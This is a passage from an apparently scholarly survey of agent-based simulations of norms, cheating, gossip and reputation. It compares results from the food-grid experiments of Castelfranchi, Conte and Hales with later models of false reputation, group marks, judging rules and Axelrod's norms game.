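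Retaliation on the grid doesn't meet a definition of "sanction" that Conte, who worked on the original model, later helped to write. *A cognitive model of punishment* (Giardini, Andrighetto and Conte, 2010) distinguishes three responses to an offence by the aims of the agent responding. An agent taking revenge wants to make the offender suffer and to show that the victim won't put up with such treatment. An agent that punishes wants to repay the offence in proportion, to deter the offender from repeating it, or both. An agent that sanctions also wants the offender to recognise that a norm exists and that it has broken it, so that it will obey for the norm's sake. A follower on the grid has none of these aims. It takes food from a marked cheater under the same conditions in which the cheater would take food from it, and the cheater cannot register why.

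The scores are the same whether the retaliation is called a sanction or a price, and they show little loss to the cheaters in any case. With memory, the cheaters finished 76 points higher than without it in the original program and 55 points lower in Hales's, a change of about 1% either way. In the original program, they gained more elsewhere than they lost to retaliation.

The distinction matters when cheaters can change their behaviour. A penalty can deter only agents that respond to their losses, and a sanction in the 2010 sense works only on agents that can recognise a norm. Strategic agents on the grid neither respond to losses nor recognise norms. The grid experiments therefore measure how far retaliation compensates the victims but can't show whether it would discourage theft.

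In Bhui and colleagues' mathematical model, strategies can spread or die out, and a thief loses its good reputation only if its victim had one. Tolerating theft from people with bad reputations can then sustain cooperation, provided that theft hurts the victim much more than it helps the thief. Enforcers need no separate reward, because they keep what they take. Enforcers also gain on the grid, where a follower earns 16 points by retaliating successfully, whereas punishment in other models lowers the punisher's own payoff. But reputation in Bhui and colleagues' model is the shared opinion of the whole community, so anyone can steal from a thief with a bad reputation without losing a good one.

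Saam and Harrer built a version with what they considered proper sanctions. All agents know that the norm applies to everyone, but half of them ignore it. A follower that sees one of them attack an agent in a neighbouring cell gives up 4 points to take 6 from the attacker, and gains a unit of "power" that makes the food it finds more valuable. Followers ended up ahead of blind agents but behind strategic ones. They also gave the norm-breakers less strength at the start, taxed followers and shared the proceeds among all agents, so we can't tell from the result how much difference imposing the norm on everyone made.

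Andrighetto and Villatoro's *The Normative Power of Sanction* compared punishment and sanction more directly. One hundred agents repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma, and those that cooperated could then penalise those that didn't. A punishment only took points away, while a sanction took the same number of points and also told the offender that it had broken a norm, which made the norm weigh more heavily in its later decisions. With a penalty of 5 points, a population using sanctions needed 31,221 penalties, compared with 37,757 for one using punishment, and its total costs were about 17% lower. With a penalty of 3 points, only sanctions produced cooperation, and only if at least 70 of the agents already held the norm at the start. When the researchers switched off all penalties after 600 steps, cooperation lasted longer among agents that had experienced sanctions.

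Much of this follows from Andrighetto and Villatoro's decision to count a sanction three times as much as a punishment towards the importance an agent attached to the norm. They took their weights from psychological research on littering, and the advantage of sanctions would shrink if real offenders took less notice of being told off.

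## Passing on the names of cheaters

A follower with a private memory learns nothing from the robberies its neighbours suffer. As a second remedy, Castelfranchi and colleagues let followers tell one another whom they had marked as cheaters. Nothing else changed from the version with private memory, so the difference between the two sets of results measures the effect of gossip.

### How marks travel

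Hales describes the exchange in most detail. When a follower's turn comes, it does the following before it eats, moves or attacks:

1. It checks which agents stand in the four cells next to its own.
2. It ignores any neighbour that it has already marked as a cheater.
3. It copies all the cheater marks held by the other neighbours into its own memory.
4. It chooses its action for the turn, using the longer list.

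The exchange doesn't reduce an agent's strength or use up its turn. Only the agent whose turn it is receives marks, and its neighbours receive theirs on their own turns. A follower treats a copied mark like one of its own. It passes the mark on, never deletes it, and robs the named agent whenever the strategic rule allows. A cheater's name can therefore spread across the grid through followers that have never met that cheater.

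The second step would protect followers from liars, but nobody lies in this experiment. Cheaters keep no marks, so a follower that consults a cheater it still trusts learns nothing, and every mark is correct, as before.

### What gossip was worth

Both teams again mixed 25 followers with 25 strategic agents.

| Version | Strength of cheaters | Strength of followers | Gap | Attacks by cheaters | Attacks by followers |
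|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi and colleagues, private memory | 5,973 | 3,764 | 2,209 | 3,142 | 1,284 |
| Castelfranchi and colleagues, gossip | 4,968 | 4,734 | 234 | 2,417 | 2,031 |
| Hales, private memory | 5,329 | 2,870 | 2,459 | 3,733 | 379 |
| Hales, gossip | 4,317 | 3,880 | 437 | 2,890 | 1,489 |

Gossip nearly closed the gap, but cheaters still scored higher on average. Their remaining lead is too large to be explained by the random starting positions, since each average over 100 matches is accurate to within about 30 points. Single matches varied much more, by around 300 points for each group. If the results followed a bell curve, followers finished ahead in roughly three in ten of the original matches and one in six of Hales's.

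Compared with private memory, gossip narrowed the gap by 2,022 points in Hales's program and 1,975 in the original. Hales says the random order of turns weakened both private memory and gossip, but these figures don't support that explanation for gossip. The final gap is wider in Hales's program because private memory had done so little to narrow it.

Gossip raised the average follower's score by almost as much as it lowered the average cheater's. In the original program, the follower gained 970 points and the cheater lost 1,005. In Hales's version, the follower gained 1,010 and the cheater lost 1,012. The average for the whole population therefore hardly changed, going from 4,869 to 4,851 in the original and staying at about 4,100 in Hales's.

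The attack counts help explain this. In the original program, the two groups together attacked 4,426 times per match with private memory and 4,448 times with gossip. With gossip, followers robbed more and cheaters robbed less. The cheaters probably robbed less because they attack only agents they can match, and there were now fewer of those. An all-follower population does well because its members rarely rob one another, and gossip doesn't reproduce that benefit. Still, followers in the original program ended up as well off as agents in an all-strategic population (4,734 points against 4,727), so the norm no longer left them worse off than having no norm. Hales's followers remained about 250 points below that level.

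Gossip also made the cheaters much less equal in strength. The spread rose from 1,314 to 2,130 in the original program and from 1,563 to 2,299 in Hales's. A mark exposes a cheater only to followers at least as strong as the cheater, so weak cheaters became targets for nearly every follower, while the strongest were targets for few.

### From 625 lessons to 25

When followers gossip, one who is robbed can warn all the others, so the minimum number of robberies needed to identify every cheater falls from 625 with private memory to 25, one per cheater. At 24 points per robbery, followers then lose an average of at least 24 points each while identifying the cheaters, instead of 600.

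The minimum is 25 as long as marks belong to individual agents, because a cheater that hasn't robbed anyone has no mark to pass on. The true number is higher, since a cheater may rob a second and a third follower before the news reaches them. Hales later tested marks for whole groups, which remove the minimum of 25 but bring their own dangers.

Warnings help followers learn who the cheaters are with fewer losses. They don't prevent the next robbery, but they also let followers rob the cheaters back. This is worth much more early in the match, while the two are still about equally strong. Each successful retaliation makes the next one easier, so the spiral that impoverishes uninformed followers can then work in favour of informed ones.

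The final scores fit this explanation. By a bell-curve estimate, a randomly chosen follower was at least as strong as a randomly chosen cheater in about 7% of pairings by the end of an original match with private memory. With gossip, the figure is 46% in the original program and 43% in Hales's. Hales's followers also made 1,110 more attacks per match with gossip than with private memory. If all of these had succeeded, each cheater would have lost about 1,070 points to them, enough to account for the whole fall in the cheaters' average.

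In the two-meal encounter, followers would average 16 points and cheaters 12 if followers knew every cheater and were always strong enough to rob it back. On the grid, cheaters start stealing in the first rounds, but followers have nothing to gossip about until they have been robbed. This head start probably explains why the cheaters were still ahead.

### Why the speed of gossip matters

A small model can illustrate how much depends on speed. It is much simpler than the grid, and none of the teams used it.

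Suppose a cheater has just robbed one of 25 followers. Each follower consults another follower, picked at random, k times per round. Once i followers know about the cheater, each of the others has a chance of about k × i/24 of hearing the news in the next round. The news spreads slowly at first, when few can pass it on, and then faster. Adding up the expected waiting times gives the average delay for the 24 followers that were not robbed:

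delay = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/24) / k ≈ 3.8 / k rounds

A follower's loss is the robbery rate times the points lost per robbery times the delay. If all the cheaters' attacks in the original program were successful robberies of followers, each cheater robbed each follower about once every 400 rounds. With 25 cheaters and 24 points lost per robbery, a follower would then lose about 25 × 24 / 400 = 1.5 points for each round of delay.

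| Each follower consults another | Average delay in rounds | Robberies before the warnings arrive | Loss per follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 5 rounds | 19 | 1.2 | 28 |
| Every 50 rounds | 189 | 12 | 283 |
| Never | 400 | 25 | 600 |

The last line is for followers who learn only by being robbed, and it gives the same 600 points as before. The other two lines leave out this kind of learning. Including it would shorten the slow delay to about 100 rounds and the fast one to 17.

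With fast gossip, a follower suffers about one robbery by cheaters it still trusts, and it can then start retaliating while it is nearly their equal. After a dozen such robberies, it has lost nearly 300 points, when everyone started with 40. Slow gossip can therefore spread the same names eventually, but too late to be of much use.

On the actual grid, a follower has about one other follower next to it at any moment. If that neighbour were a different agent every round, news of a cheater would take only four rounds to reach the average follower. Agents stay put while they eat and have little room to move, so the news must spread more slowly than that.

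Faster information also helps cooperators in other models. In *Clustering Drives Cooperation on Reputation Networks, All Else Fixed* (2022), each agent has a fixed set of friends and asks them about a partner before deciding how to act. It listens only to friends it still believes to be cooperators, much as followers on the grid ignore marked neighbours. With gossip, agents needed fewer meetings with the same partners before cooperation became advantageous.

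Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin calculated how much gossip a population needs. In their model, players decide whether to help one another at a cost to themselves, and they judge others by what they observe. Because each player sees different things and sometimes makes mistakes, opinions diverge. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) restates the effect of gossip as

1 − h_G = (1 − h) × e^(−τ)

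Here h is the chance that a player thinks well of a given person, h_G is that chance when another player already thinks well of the same person, and τ is the amount of gossip between rounds of observation. The two players' opinions are independent if there is no gossip, and all players agree if gossip is unlimited.

The paper then gives the minimum τ at which players that help only those in good standing can resist both unconditional helpers and players that never help. If the recipient gains twice what the helper loses and players misjudge 2% of what they see, the formula gives a minimum of about 0.32, which is enough to remove 27% of the disagreement. If the recipient gains five times what the helper loses, removing 11% is enough.

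In this model, then, a moderate amount of gossip is enough for norm followers to compete successfully with cheaters. This is partly because they can respond to cheaters more easily than followers on the grid, who have to win a fight. Refusing to help spares a follower the loss that helping would bring, and it works equally well against strong and weak cheaters.

### Crowding and unequal numbers

Castelfranchi and colleagues summarise a study in which Paolucci, Marsero and Conte (1997) tested whether the results held under other conditions, including different densities of agents on the grid. Followers did better when the grid was crowded. Castelfranchi and colleagues compare this to Hobbes's argument for rules, that in a harsh enough world the pursuit of personal advantage no longer makes the group richer.

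Crowding should also speed up gossip, because each agent has more neighbours. The average is two with 50 agents on the grid and would be just over three with 80. But crowding also gives cheaters more eaters to rob, and followers that couldn't exchange information never matched the cheaters, even at extreme densities. Castelfranchi and colleagues conclude that followers can compete only if knowledge spreads rapidly.

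The study also compared different ways of treating known cheaters. Squazzoni, in *Reputation in Artificial Societies*, a review of Conte and Paolucci's 2002 book of the same name, lists three:

- "Absolute" followers apply the norm to every agent.
- "Quasi-rational" followers attack any known cheater, however strong it is.
- "Rational" followers treat a known cheater as cheaters treat everyone, and so attack it only if it is no stronger than they are.

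The results above come from the rational version. It worked best when followers and cheaters were equal in number, but the quasi-rational version did better in every population where their numbers differed.

This is surprising, since an agent that attacks a stronger one wins no food and loses 4 points. Where followers are in the majority, their numbers could explain it. Under the original rules, four followers surrounding a strong cheater can take 16 points from it in a round while losing 4 points each, weakening it until one of them can rob it. The benefit of reckless attacks is harder to explain when followers are in the minority.

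Unequal shares should also change the value of gossip. Giardini and colleagues write that gossip levelled the outcomes of the two groups "if numerically balanced". The balance matters because the followers, as a group, must suffer at least one robbery to identify each cheater. With 40 followers and 10 cheaters, that means at least 10 robberies, or one for every four followers, while with 10 followers and 40 cheaters it means at least 40, or four per follower.

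A small group of followers also has fewer people to spread the news. If followers in the contact model consult one another in proportion to their numbers, starting from the fast rate above, the average delay is 13 rounds for a group of 40 and 38 rounds for a group of 10. Gossip should therefore protect an established norm better than a new one, because a few followers surrounded by cheaters would have many cheaters to learn about and few other followers to tell them.

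### How far word has to travel

In the grid experiments, followers either exchange marks with their neighbours or don't exchange them. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) varied the distance over which agents could share their opinions. These agents learned their behaviour by trial and error instead of being fixed as followers or cheaters.

In one of the two test worlds, called Harvest, ten agents gather apples on a grid. Apples grow back faster where more of them remain, and not at all where none are left, so greedy picking ruins the harvest for everyone. Agents can also fire a beam that temporarily removes another agent from play. An agent lowers its opinion of another for taking the last apples in view, being nearby when no apples are left, or firing at an agent in good standing. It raises its opinion of an agent that leaves the last apples alone. Agents within a set distance of one another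 then average their opinions.

Without reputation, the average harvest peaked at about 67 apples per agent early in training and then fell to around 50 as the agents learned to strip the trees. With reputation, it rose above 110 whether agents shared opinions with nobody, with agents up to five cells away, or with everyone. Wider sharing increased the harvest further and left more apples for later in the match. Agents aimed their beams most accurately at those with a bad reputation when they shared opinions with everyone.

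Sharing with everyone, however, made the harvests less equal. Wu suggests that an agent with a bad name could not escape it, and that repeated removal from play gave it little chance to recover. On the food grid, gossip also widened the differences among cheaters. Sharing only with nearby agents kept the harvests about as equal as no sharing did, and kept most of the gain in sustainability.

Most of the improvement in Harvest did not come from gossip. Wu added each agent's reputation directly to the reward it learned from, and calculated that reputation from everyone's opinions even when agents did not share them. Agents in Harvest therefore gained from a good reputation in itself, unlike agents on the food grid. Only the differences between the three sharing distances show what gossip contributed.

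In the second test world, 15 agents played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of five, with new groups drawn every round. Agents with reputations cooperated in about 95% of rounds, almost regardless of how far gossip spread. Wu attributes this to agents soon meeting most of the others anyway. Any two agents have a 29% chance of sharing a group in a given round and a 97% chance of doing so at least once in ten rounds. Gossip helps most where agents learn slowly from experience, as on the food grid, where a follower might wait hundreds of rounds before a particular cheater robbed it.

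### When knowledge passes to the next generation

None of the grid experiments so far let successful agents reproduce. Paolucci and Conte added reproduction to the model and compared how well followers and cheaters reproduced when agents knew one another's reputations. They conclude that acting for the good of others may bring an adaptive advantage, and they use this to challenge the common assumption that agents are egoists by nature.

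In a review that covers similar experiments from Conte and Paolucci's later book, Squazzoni reports that norm followers reproduced faster than cheaters when children inherited what their parents knew about others' reputations, but norm following could not sustain itself if that knowledge died with the parents.

The cheaters' head start would explain this difference. Like a follower in the first round, a newborn follower with an empty memory has yet to discover who the cheaters are, so they can exploit it. A newborn with its parents' list can retaliate from the beginning. The successful strategy was to obey the norm, withhold its protection from known cheaters, and pass their names on to offspring, so the result doesn't show that obeying the norm is an advantage by itself.

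### Gossip that clears a cheater's name

Followers on the grid can respond to a cheater only by robbing it. In *Reciprocity, Normative Reputation, and the Development of Mutual Obligation in Gift-Giving Societies*, Younger (2004) simulated gossip among followers that never steal, even from known cheaters. They share food, goods and information with any agent they don't think badly of. Cheaters share nothing and rob weaker agents. A cheater with a bad reputation therefore misses out on gifts and mates, but followers don't take its food.

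The agents live on a 20 by 20 landscape with five food centres, and they also need sleep, company and something to do. Strength in this model is a running tally of food eaten, stolen and lost, minus one point per step. Agents can survive with negative strength.

Younger first imitated the 1998 experiment. Thirty followers and thirty cheaters lived for 4,000 steps without having children, and a single theft permanently gave the thief a bad reputation with its victim. Over 100 runs, gossip raised the followers' average from −791 to −466 and lowered the cheaters' from 901 to 574. The gap between the two groups shrank by 39%, compared with 89% on the original food grid. Followers that only withhold gifts seem to recover less than followers that take food back.

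In the main experiments, the society lasted for ten lifetimes and agents had children. Each child was equally likely to be a follower or a cheater, whatever its parents were, so neither type could take over. Younger also replaced the permanent mark with a score that could rise and fall. A theft lowered the victim's opinion of the thief by a tenth of the goods taken, while a first mating raised the partners' opinions of each other by 100 points. When one follower told another its score for a third agent, the listener replaced its own score with the average of the two. Followers acted only on whether a score was negative.

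Under these rules, gossip can restore a cheater's reputation. Suppose a cheater steals 50 units of food from a follower that had no opinion of it, and the victim's score for the cheater falls to −5. The victim then talks to a former mate of the cheater, whose score for the cheater is 100. The victim's score becomes the average of the two, 47.5, so it is willing to share with the cheater again.

Younger ran the experiment for agents living as individuals and for agents living in families under leaders. In some runs, followers could also flee from agents they thought badly of. The table gives average strength over five runs.

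| Society | Followers, no gossip | Followers, gossip | Cheaters, no gossip | Cheaters, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | −133 | −167 | 170 | 193 |
| Individuals, with flight | −197 | −159 | 239 | 206 |
| Families and leaders | −257 | −282 | 322 | 352 |
| Families and leaders, with flight | −228 | −247 | 289 | 290 |

Followers were slightly poorer with gossip in three of the four societies. With only five runs each, most of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs, so they don't prove that gossip did harm. But no gain came close to the 325 points in the first experiment.

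Followers did better with gossip only in the society of individuals that could flee, where gossip raised the flight rate from 0.029 to 0.040 per step. Younger writes that gossip made flight rarer, because good reports outweighed the victims' bad ones. This was true in families, where the rate fell from 0.032 to 0.018, but not among individuals.

Younger was more interested in mutual obligation, measured as the sum of everyone's opinions of an agent. Among individuals without flight, gossip tripled this figure for followers, from 890 to 2,760, and raised it fivefold for cheaters, from 360 to 1,880. Younger takes this as a sign of a more cohesive society and points out that hunter-gatherers seldom cast someone out for a single offence. But with gossip, followers shared food no more often, and cheaters stole about 8% more often.

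## False reports, mistakes and judging whole groups

The gossip experiments on the food grid assumed that followers never lied or made mistakes, that passing on a name was free, and that marks were permanent. Hales considers permanent marks reasonably plausible as long as every report is true and is about a single agent. Other researchers dropped these assumptions one at a time, and Hales let a mark cover a whole group.

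### Undeserved good and bad names

Paolucci addressed the problem of wrong marks in *False reputation in social control* (2000), and Squazzoni describes the false-reputation model from Paolucci's later book with Conte. Followers in that model record respectful agents as well as cheaters. They still accept news only from agents they believe to be respectful, and when two neighbours disagree about someone, a follower believes one of them at random.

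Followers' records can be wrong for two reasons. First, a follower may record a stronger neighbour as respectful because that neighbour did not attack it, but a strategic agent can hold back for selfish reasons. For example, it may have found free food, which comes before attacking on the list of actions. Second, the program adds copying errors when a follower updates its records from a neighbour's.

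Undeserved good reputations helped cheaters considerably, while undeserved bad ones did followers much less harm. Giardini and colleagues report that followers lost the whole benefit of gossip once cheaters bluffed and errors in the cheaters' favour spread. Conte and Paolucci conclude from this that caution means passing on bad news even when it is uncertain, but good news only when it is certain. They consider even false accusations less dangerous than silence.

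Squazzoni gives no figures, but the grid's energy values may explain the difference. If a follower spares a cheater it could have robbed because the cheater has an undeserved good reputation, the follower misses a gain of 16 points and the cheater avoids a loss of 24, which leaves the cheater 40 points further ahead. If a follower robs another follower because of a false accusation, the robber gains 16 points and the victim loses 24, so followers as a group lose 8 points and cheaters gain nothing. By this count, sparing one cheater harms the followers' position as much as robbing five innocent followers.

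This leaves out revenge, in which the victim of a mistaken robbery marks the robber as a cheater and the two may keep robbing each other. When marks apply to individuals, revenge spreads slowly, because followers who believe the original accusation ignore the accused agent's reports.

### Repeating a rumour

Followers on the grid don't distinguish their own marks from copied ones, but people usually do. "I think she is a bad dentist" is the speaker's own evaluation, which Conte and Paolucci call "image". "People say she is a bad dentist" is a rumour, and they keep the word "reputation" for this. Di Tosto, whose 2009 doctoral thesis builds on their theory, explains that someone who repeats a rumour vouches only for its existence. The speaker need not believe it and usually doesn't reveal where it came from.

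Rumours make more information available, because people can pass on unchecked claims without fear of reprisal. Rumours also make lying safer. *Exploiting Reputation in Distributed Virtual Environments* (Quattrociocchi and Conte, 2011) reviews market simulations that compare these effects. In one set-up, 15 buyers choose among 100 sellers whose goods range in quality from 1 to 100. Each turn, a buyer asks another agent one question and makes one purchase. Sellers leave when their stock runs out and are replaced by unknown ones, so buyers always need fresh information. Buyers also have a motive to mislead one another, because good sellers are scarce.

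When nobody lied, buyers ended up with goods of the same quality whether or not they could pass on rumours, but they reached that quality sooner with rumours. They also answered "I don't know" less often over time. The researchers then varied the share of buyers that gave false information. Rumours led to better purchases until about 60% of informants were lying, and to worse ones above that. Quality fell more steeply with each added liar when rumours circulated, because false reports spread as easily as true ones.

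Giardini and colleagues describe a similar result for a simulated industrial district, where firms look for good suppliers and can mislead their competitors. At the same rates of lying, product quality was higher when firms exchanged anonymous rumours than when they gave evaluations under their own names, which exposed them to retaliation.

In both results, buyers can test a rumour with a purchase and go elsewhere if it proves false. A follower on the grid tests an accusation by robbing the accused, and makes an enemy if the accusation was false. The follower also learns nothing from the robbery, because followers and cheaters lose a meal in the same way.

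Listeners can protect themselves by judging the informant too. Giardini and colleagues describe a system called Repage, in which a buyer hears from an informant that a seller is very good. The buyer asks six other agents about the informant. Three speak well of it and three speak badly, so the buyer tries a small, low-risk purchase. When this goes well, the buyer thinks better of the seller, the informant and the three agents that spoke well of the informant, and worse of the other three. In *Social Reputation*, Hahn, Fley and colleagues (2007) likewise calculate an informant's credibility from its record of true and false reports, which followers on the grid do not keep.

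### Marks that expire

When marks are permanent, rare mistakes accumulate. If each follower has a 1 in 2,000 chance per round of wrongly marking any particular fellow follower, it will have wrongly marked about 63% of them by the end of a 2,000-round match, even without gossip. If marks lapsed after 100 rounds on average, it would have only about 5% wrongly marked at any time.

But correct marks would lapse too. A follower that relies on its own experience and is robbed by the same cheater once every 400 rounds would remember that cheater only a fifth of the time. Gossip could restore the correct mark, but it would also bring back false marks that other followers still held.

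Forgetting is more useful against undeserved good reputations. Giardini and colleagues point out that eBay ratings lean heavily towards praise, and that a seller with a long good record can sell poor goods for a while before its score suffers. They cite a proposal by Dellarocas to erase all ratings except the latest one. On the grid, good reputations need no such limit, because an agent that robs another immediately loses its good reputation with the victim.

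### One mark for a whole group

Hales extended the grid model so that followers keep one mark for each group instead of each agent. Every agent belongs to one of several groups of equal size, identified by a label, such as a colour, that everyone can see. If a red agent robs a follower that is eating its own food, the follower marks all red agents as cheaters and applies the strategic rule to them all. Conte and Paolucci call this spread of a reputation from one agent to others like it "contagion" and distinguish it from gossip.

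In the most favourable experiments, each group contained only followers or only cheaters. Hales divided the 50 agents into either ten groups of five or two groups of 25, so followers learned about five or 25 cheaters from a single robbery. The table orders Hales's results by the smallest number of robberies needed for every follower to identify every cheater.

| A mark covers | Gossip | Minimum robberies | Strength of cheaters | Strength of followers | Followers' lead |
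|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | No | 625 | 5,329 | 2,870 | −2,459 |
| Five like-minded agents | No | 125 | 4,767 | 3,416 | −1,351 |
| One agent | Yes | 25 | 4,317 | 3,880 | −437 |
| 25 like-minded agents | No | 25 | 4,281 | 3,960 | −321 |
| Five like-minded agents | Yes | 5 | 3,906 | 4,370 | 464 |
| 25 like-minded agents | Yes | 1 | 3,730 | 4,559 | 829 |

With gossip and like-minded groups, followers finished ahead of the cheaters in an estimated five out of six matches when there were ten groups and roughly nine out of ten when there were two groups, assuming the results follow a bell curve.

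The number of robberies needed before followers retaliate seems to matter more than how they learn about cheaters. Gossip about individuals and private memory of two large groups both required at least 25 robberies, and followers trailed cheaters by similar amounts under each. Followers took the lead only when the minimum fell to five, which let them start robbing cheaters back almost from the beginning of the match. From then on, followers had an advantage because they spared one another, while cheaters also robbed other cheaters.

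The reversal did not make the population richer. With two groups and gossip, the 50 agents averaged about 4,145 points, close to the 4,134 in Hales's all-strategic population. Followers ended slightly richer than in an all-follower population (4,559 points against 4,451). They also attacked more than twice as often as that whole population did, so part of their wealth evidently came from robbing the cheaters.

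### One agent in the wrong group

Hales then swapped one agent from each of the two like-minded groups, so that one group had 24 followers and one cheater and the other had 24 cheaters and one follower. Group membership still predicted how 48 of the 50 agents behaved, but the followers lost their lead. With gossip, they averaged 3,993 points and the cheaters 4,146.

Under the published rules, the followers' cooperation breaks down as follows:

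1. A blue cheater robs a red follower, which marks all blue agents as cheaters. The mark is right about 24 of them and wrong about the lone blue follower.
2. The red cheater robs a red follower. The victim marks all red agents as cheaters, including the other 23 followers in its own group.
3. That victim now robs other red followers whenever it is strong enough. They mark red as well, although the agent that robbed them was a follower.
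4. Red followers that have marked blue also rob the lone blue follower, which gives it a reason to mark red.
5. Followers that still trust red agents copy the mark against red from their red neighbours. They then have no reason to spare anyone in their own group.
6. Once a follower has marked both colours, it applies the strategic rule to everybody. It also stops accepting news, because it trusts no neighbour, and its marks never lapse.

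The second step probably happens early. When Hales mixed cheaters with followers that had no memory, each cheater attacked about once every 13 rounds, so the red cheater would likely rob a red follower within the first few dozen rounds of a 2,000-round match.

The other measures confirm that followers turned into strategic agents. With like-minded groups, the spread of strength among followers was 713, and the whole population made 4,337 attacks per match. After the swap, the spread among followers rose to 1,791 and attacks rose to 5,227, close to the spread of 1,880 and the 5,120 attacks in Hales's all-strategic population.

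Gossip still helped followers after the swap, since without it they averaged only 3,683 points and the cheaters 4,374. Hales explains that gossip made the general collapse of trust happen sooner, so followers gave up the norm earlier and spent less time sparing agents that robbed them.

The same breakdown occurred when Hales divided the agents at random into ten groups of five, which gave each group only a 2.5% chance of containing no cheater. With gossip, followers averaged 3,820 points and cheaters 4,286. Without it, followers averaged 3,116 and cheaters 4,926. Followers in these random groups trailed cheaters by less than followers with a private memory of individuals did, probably because wrong marks also released them from the norm.

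### Why the labels had to be perfect

A group keeps its good reputation only if none of its members robs an owner that respects the norm. If each member of a supposedly law-abiding group has a 1% chance of being a cheater, a group of five has no cheaters 95% of the time, and a group of 25 only 78%. Larger groups let followers learn faster from each robbery, but they also make it more likely that one agent will ruin the reputation of all the others.

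Hales describes, but does not simulate, an even more extreme case in which every agent but one is a follower. The cheater robs a member of another group, and the victim marks the cheater's whole group. The victim then robs an innocent member of that group, who marks the victim's group in return. In this way, one cheater could set groups of followers against one another.

This is possible because one robbery outweighs any amount of good conduct and victims do not consider why they were robbed. A follower robbed because of its group's bad reputation therefore treats the robbery as an ordinary theft. Hales suggests that agents should be aware of their own group's reputation and try to protect it, even by letting known cheaters go unpunished when retaliation would look like theft to others.

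A more forgiving rule might also have coped with the swap. If followers judged a colour by what most of its members did, they would still trust red and distrust blue, and be wrong about only two agents. Hales did not test such a rule, or a swap among ten groups, so the experiments show only that permanent, one-strike judgements of groups are fragile.

### Rules for judging others

Other models deal directly with the question of when refusing to cooperate is justified. In these models, one agent, the donor, can pay a small cost to give another a larger benefit. Others then judge the donor as good or bad by what it did and by the recipient's standing. With two possible actions and two possible standings, there are four situations to judge and therefore 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Four of these have names:

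| The donor | Stern judging | Simple standing | Image scoring | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good agent | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good agent | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad agent | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad agent | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |

Under stern judging and simple standing, an agent can refuse to help a bad one without losing its good reputation. Image scoring takes only the action into account. The robbed followers on Hales's grid also judge only the action, so they blame a robber even if it was retaliating against a group with a bad name. Excusing such robberies would remove the revenge from the chain above, but the red group would keep its bad name because the red cheater's thefts are not retaliation.

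Even a good rule is useless if nobody reports what happened. In *Social Norms of Cooperation with Costly Reputation Building* (Santos, Pacheco and Santos, 2018), recipients had to give up points to report how a donor had treated them. Everyone benefits from reports, but each agent does better when others do the reporting. The 50 agents could copy more successful agents' choices about whom to help and whether to report. Helping took 1 point from the donor and gave the recipient 5.

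The researchers let donors predict, with some errors, whether a recipient would report. Under stern judging and simple standing, a successful strategy emerged in which agents reported, and they helped only recipients who were in good standing and likely to report too. Agents gave up some of their payoff to report because being known to report brought them help. Under stern judging, cooperation survived even when reporting reduced an agent's payoff by a fifth as much as helping did and about one prediction in ten was wrong. Image scoring and shunning kept cooperation below 20%. Of the other rules, only the mirror image of simple standing, which swaps the meanings of "good" and "bad", did well.

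An agent that loses 0.1 points per encounter by reporting makes up the loss if reporting makes others 2 percentage points more likely to give it 5 points. But if donors can't tell reporters from silent agents, reporting brings no extra help, and agents do better by staying silent, however small the loss.

On the food grid, the harm from deducting points for reporting would depend on how often followers repeated old news. With about one other follower next to each follower, deducting 1 point for every exchange could total some 2,000 points over a match, about twice what gossip was worth in Hales's program. If followers lost a point only when they told a neighbour a new name, 25 followers learning about 25 cheaters would need about 600 reports, and each follower would lose about 24 points on average. Even then, a follower that listened but never reported would keep those 24 points.

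### When agents choose how to judge

Santos and colleagues imposed one judging rule on the whole population at a time, whereas Xu, García and Handfield let each agent choose its own in *Cooperation with Bottom-up Reputation Dynamics* (2019). They combined the 16 judging rules with four ways of acting to make 64 strategies: always help, never help, help only the good, or help only the bad. Agents copied the strategies of more successful agents and occasionally switched to a new one at random. They gave up nothing to report, and the recipient of help again gained five times what the helper gave up.

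In the smallest populations, cooperation collapsed to 7% of its level under the best imposed rule, and in populations of 50 or more it fell to about 3%. Strategies that never helped accounted for over 80% of the time in the long run.

Defectors, which never help, could not directly invade a population that helped only agents judged good and used one of the four named judging rules. But an agent's judging rule affects the standing of others and hardly changes its own payoff, so agents with a worse rule did about as well as everyone else, and their rule could spread by luck. In a population of 50, a strategy that starts with one agent and is as successful as the others has a 1 in 50 chance of eventually spreading to everyone. Once a poor judging rule had taken over, defectors could profit, and the population switched to defecting.

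Hales's followers could not drift like this because their judging rule was fixed in their program. The same is true of every follower in the grid experiments with gossip, so those experiments show what reliable judges can achieve but not whether a population would keep judging reliably.

Xu and colleagues restored much of the cooperation by limiting the agents' choice of rules. When agents could choose only between stern judging and simple standing, which differ only in how they judge someone who helps a bad agent, cooperation returned to 85% of the best level. Adding shunning as a third option cut this to 46%, and adding image scoring instead cut it to 36%. Cooperation can survive a small disagreement about what counts as good conduct, but not much more. The language-model agents in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) have far more room to disagree, because they judge one another in free text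 instead of choosing between two marks.

Xu and colleagues compare a reliable reputation system to a public good, which everyone uses but nobody has a personal reason to maintain. In their model, agents lost nothing by judging badly, so even free and honest reporting could not keep the system reliable. They suggest that it needs outside support, such as policing of the reports.

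## Punishment that costs the punisher

A follower on the food grid gains 16 points when it robs a known cheater. Most policing is less rewarding. Someone who confronts a queue-jumper risks a quarrel and reaches the counter no sooner than the people who kept quiet. Such punishment is called costly because it lowers the punisher's payoff as well as the cheater's. The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested whether self-interested agents would continue to punish in this way in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), and several teams have since rebuilt the simulation.

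### The norms game

Axelrod's model has 20 agents, which don't move, eat or remember one another. They play in rounds, and each agent gets one chance to cheat per round. A cheater gains 3 points and each of the other 19 agents loses 1, so each act of cheating lowers the group's total score by 16 points. If an agent doesn't cheat, nobody's score changes.

Each time an agent has a chance to cheat, the program draws a number S between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. S is the probability that each other agent sees the act, and the agent knows S before it decides whether to cheat. An agent that sees someone cheat can punish the cheater, in which case the cheater loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2.

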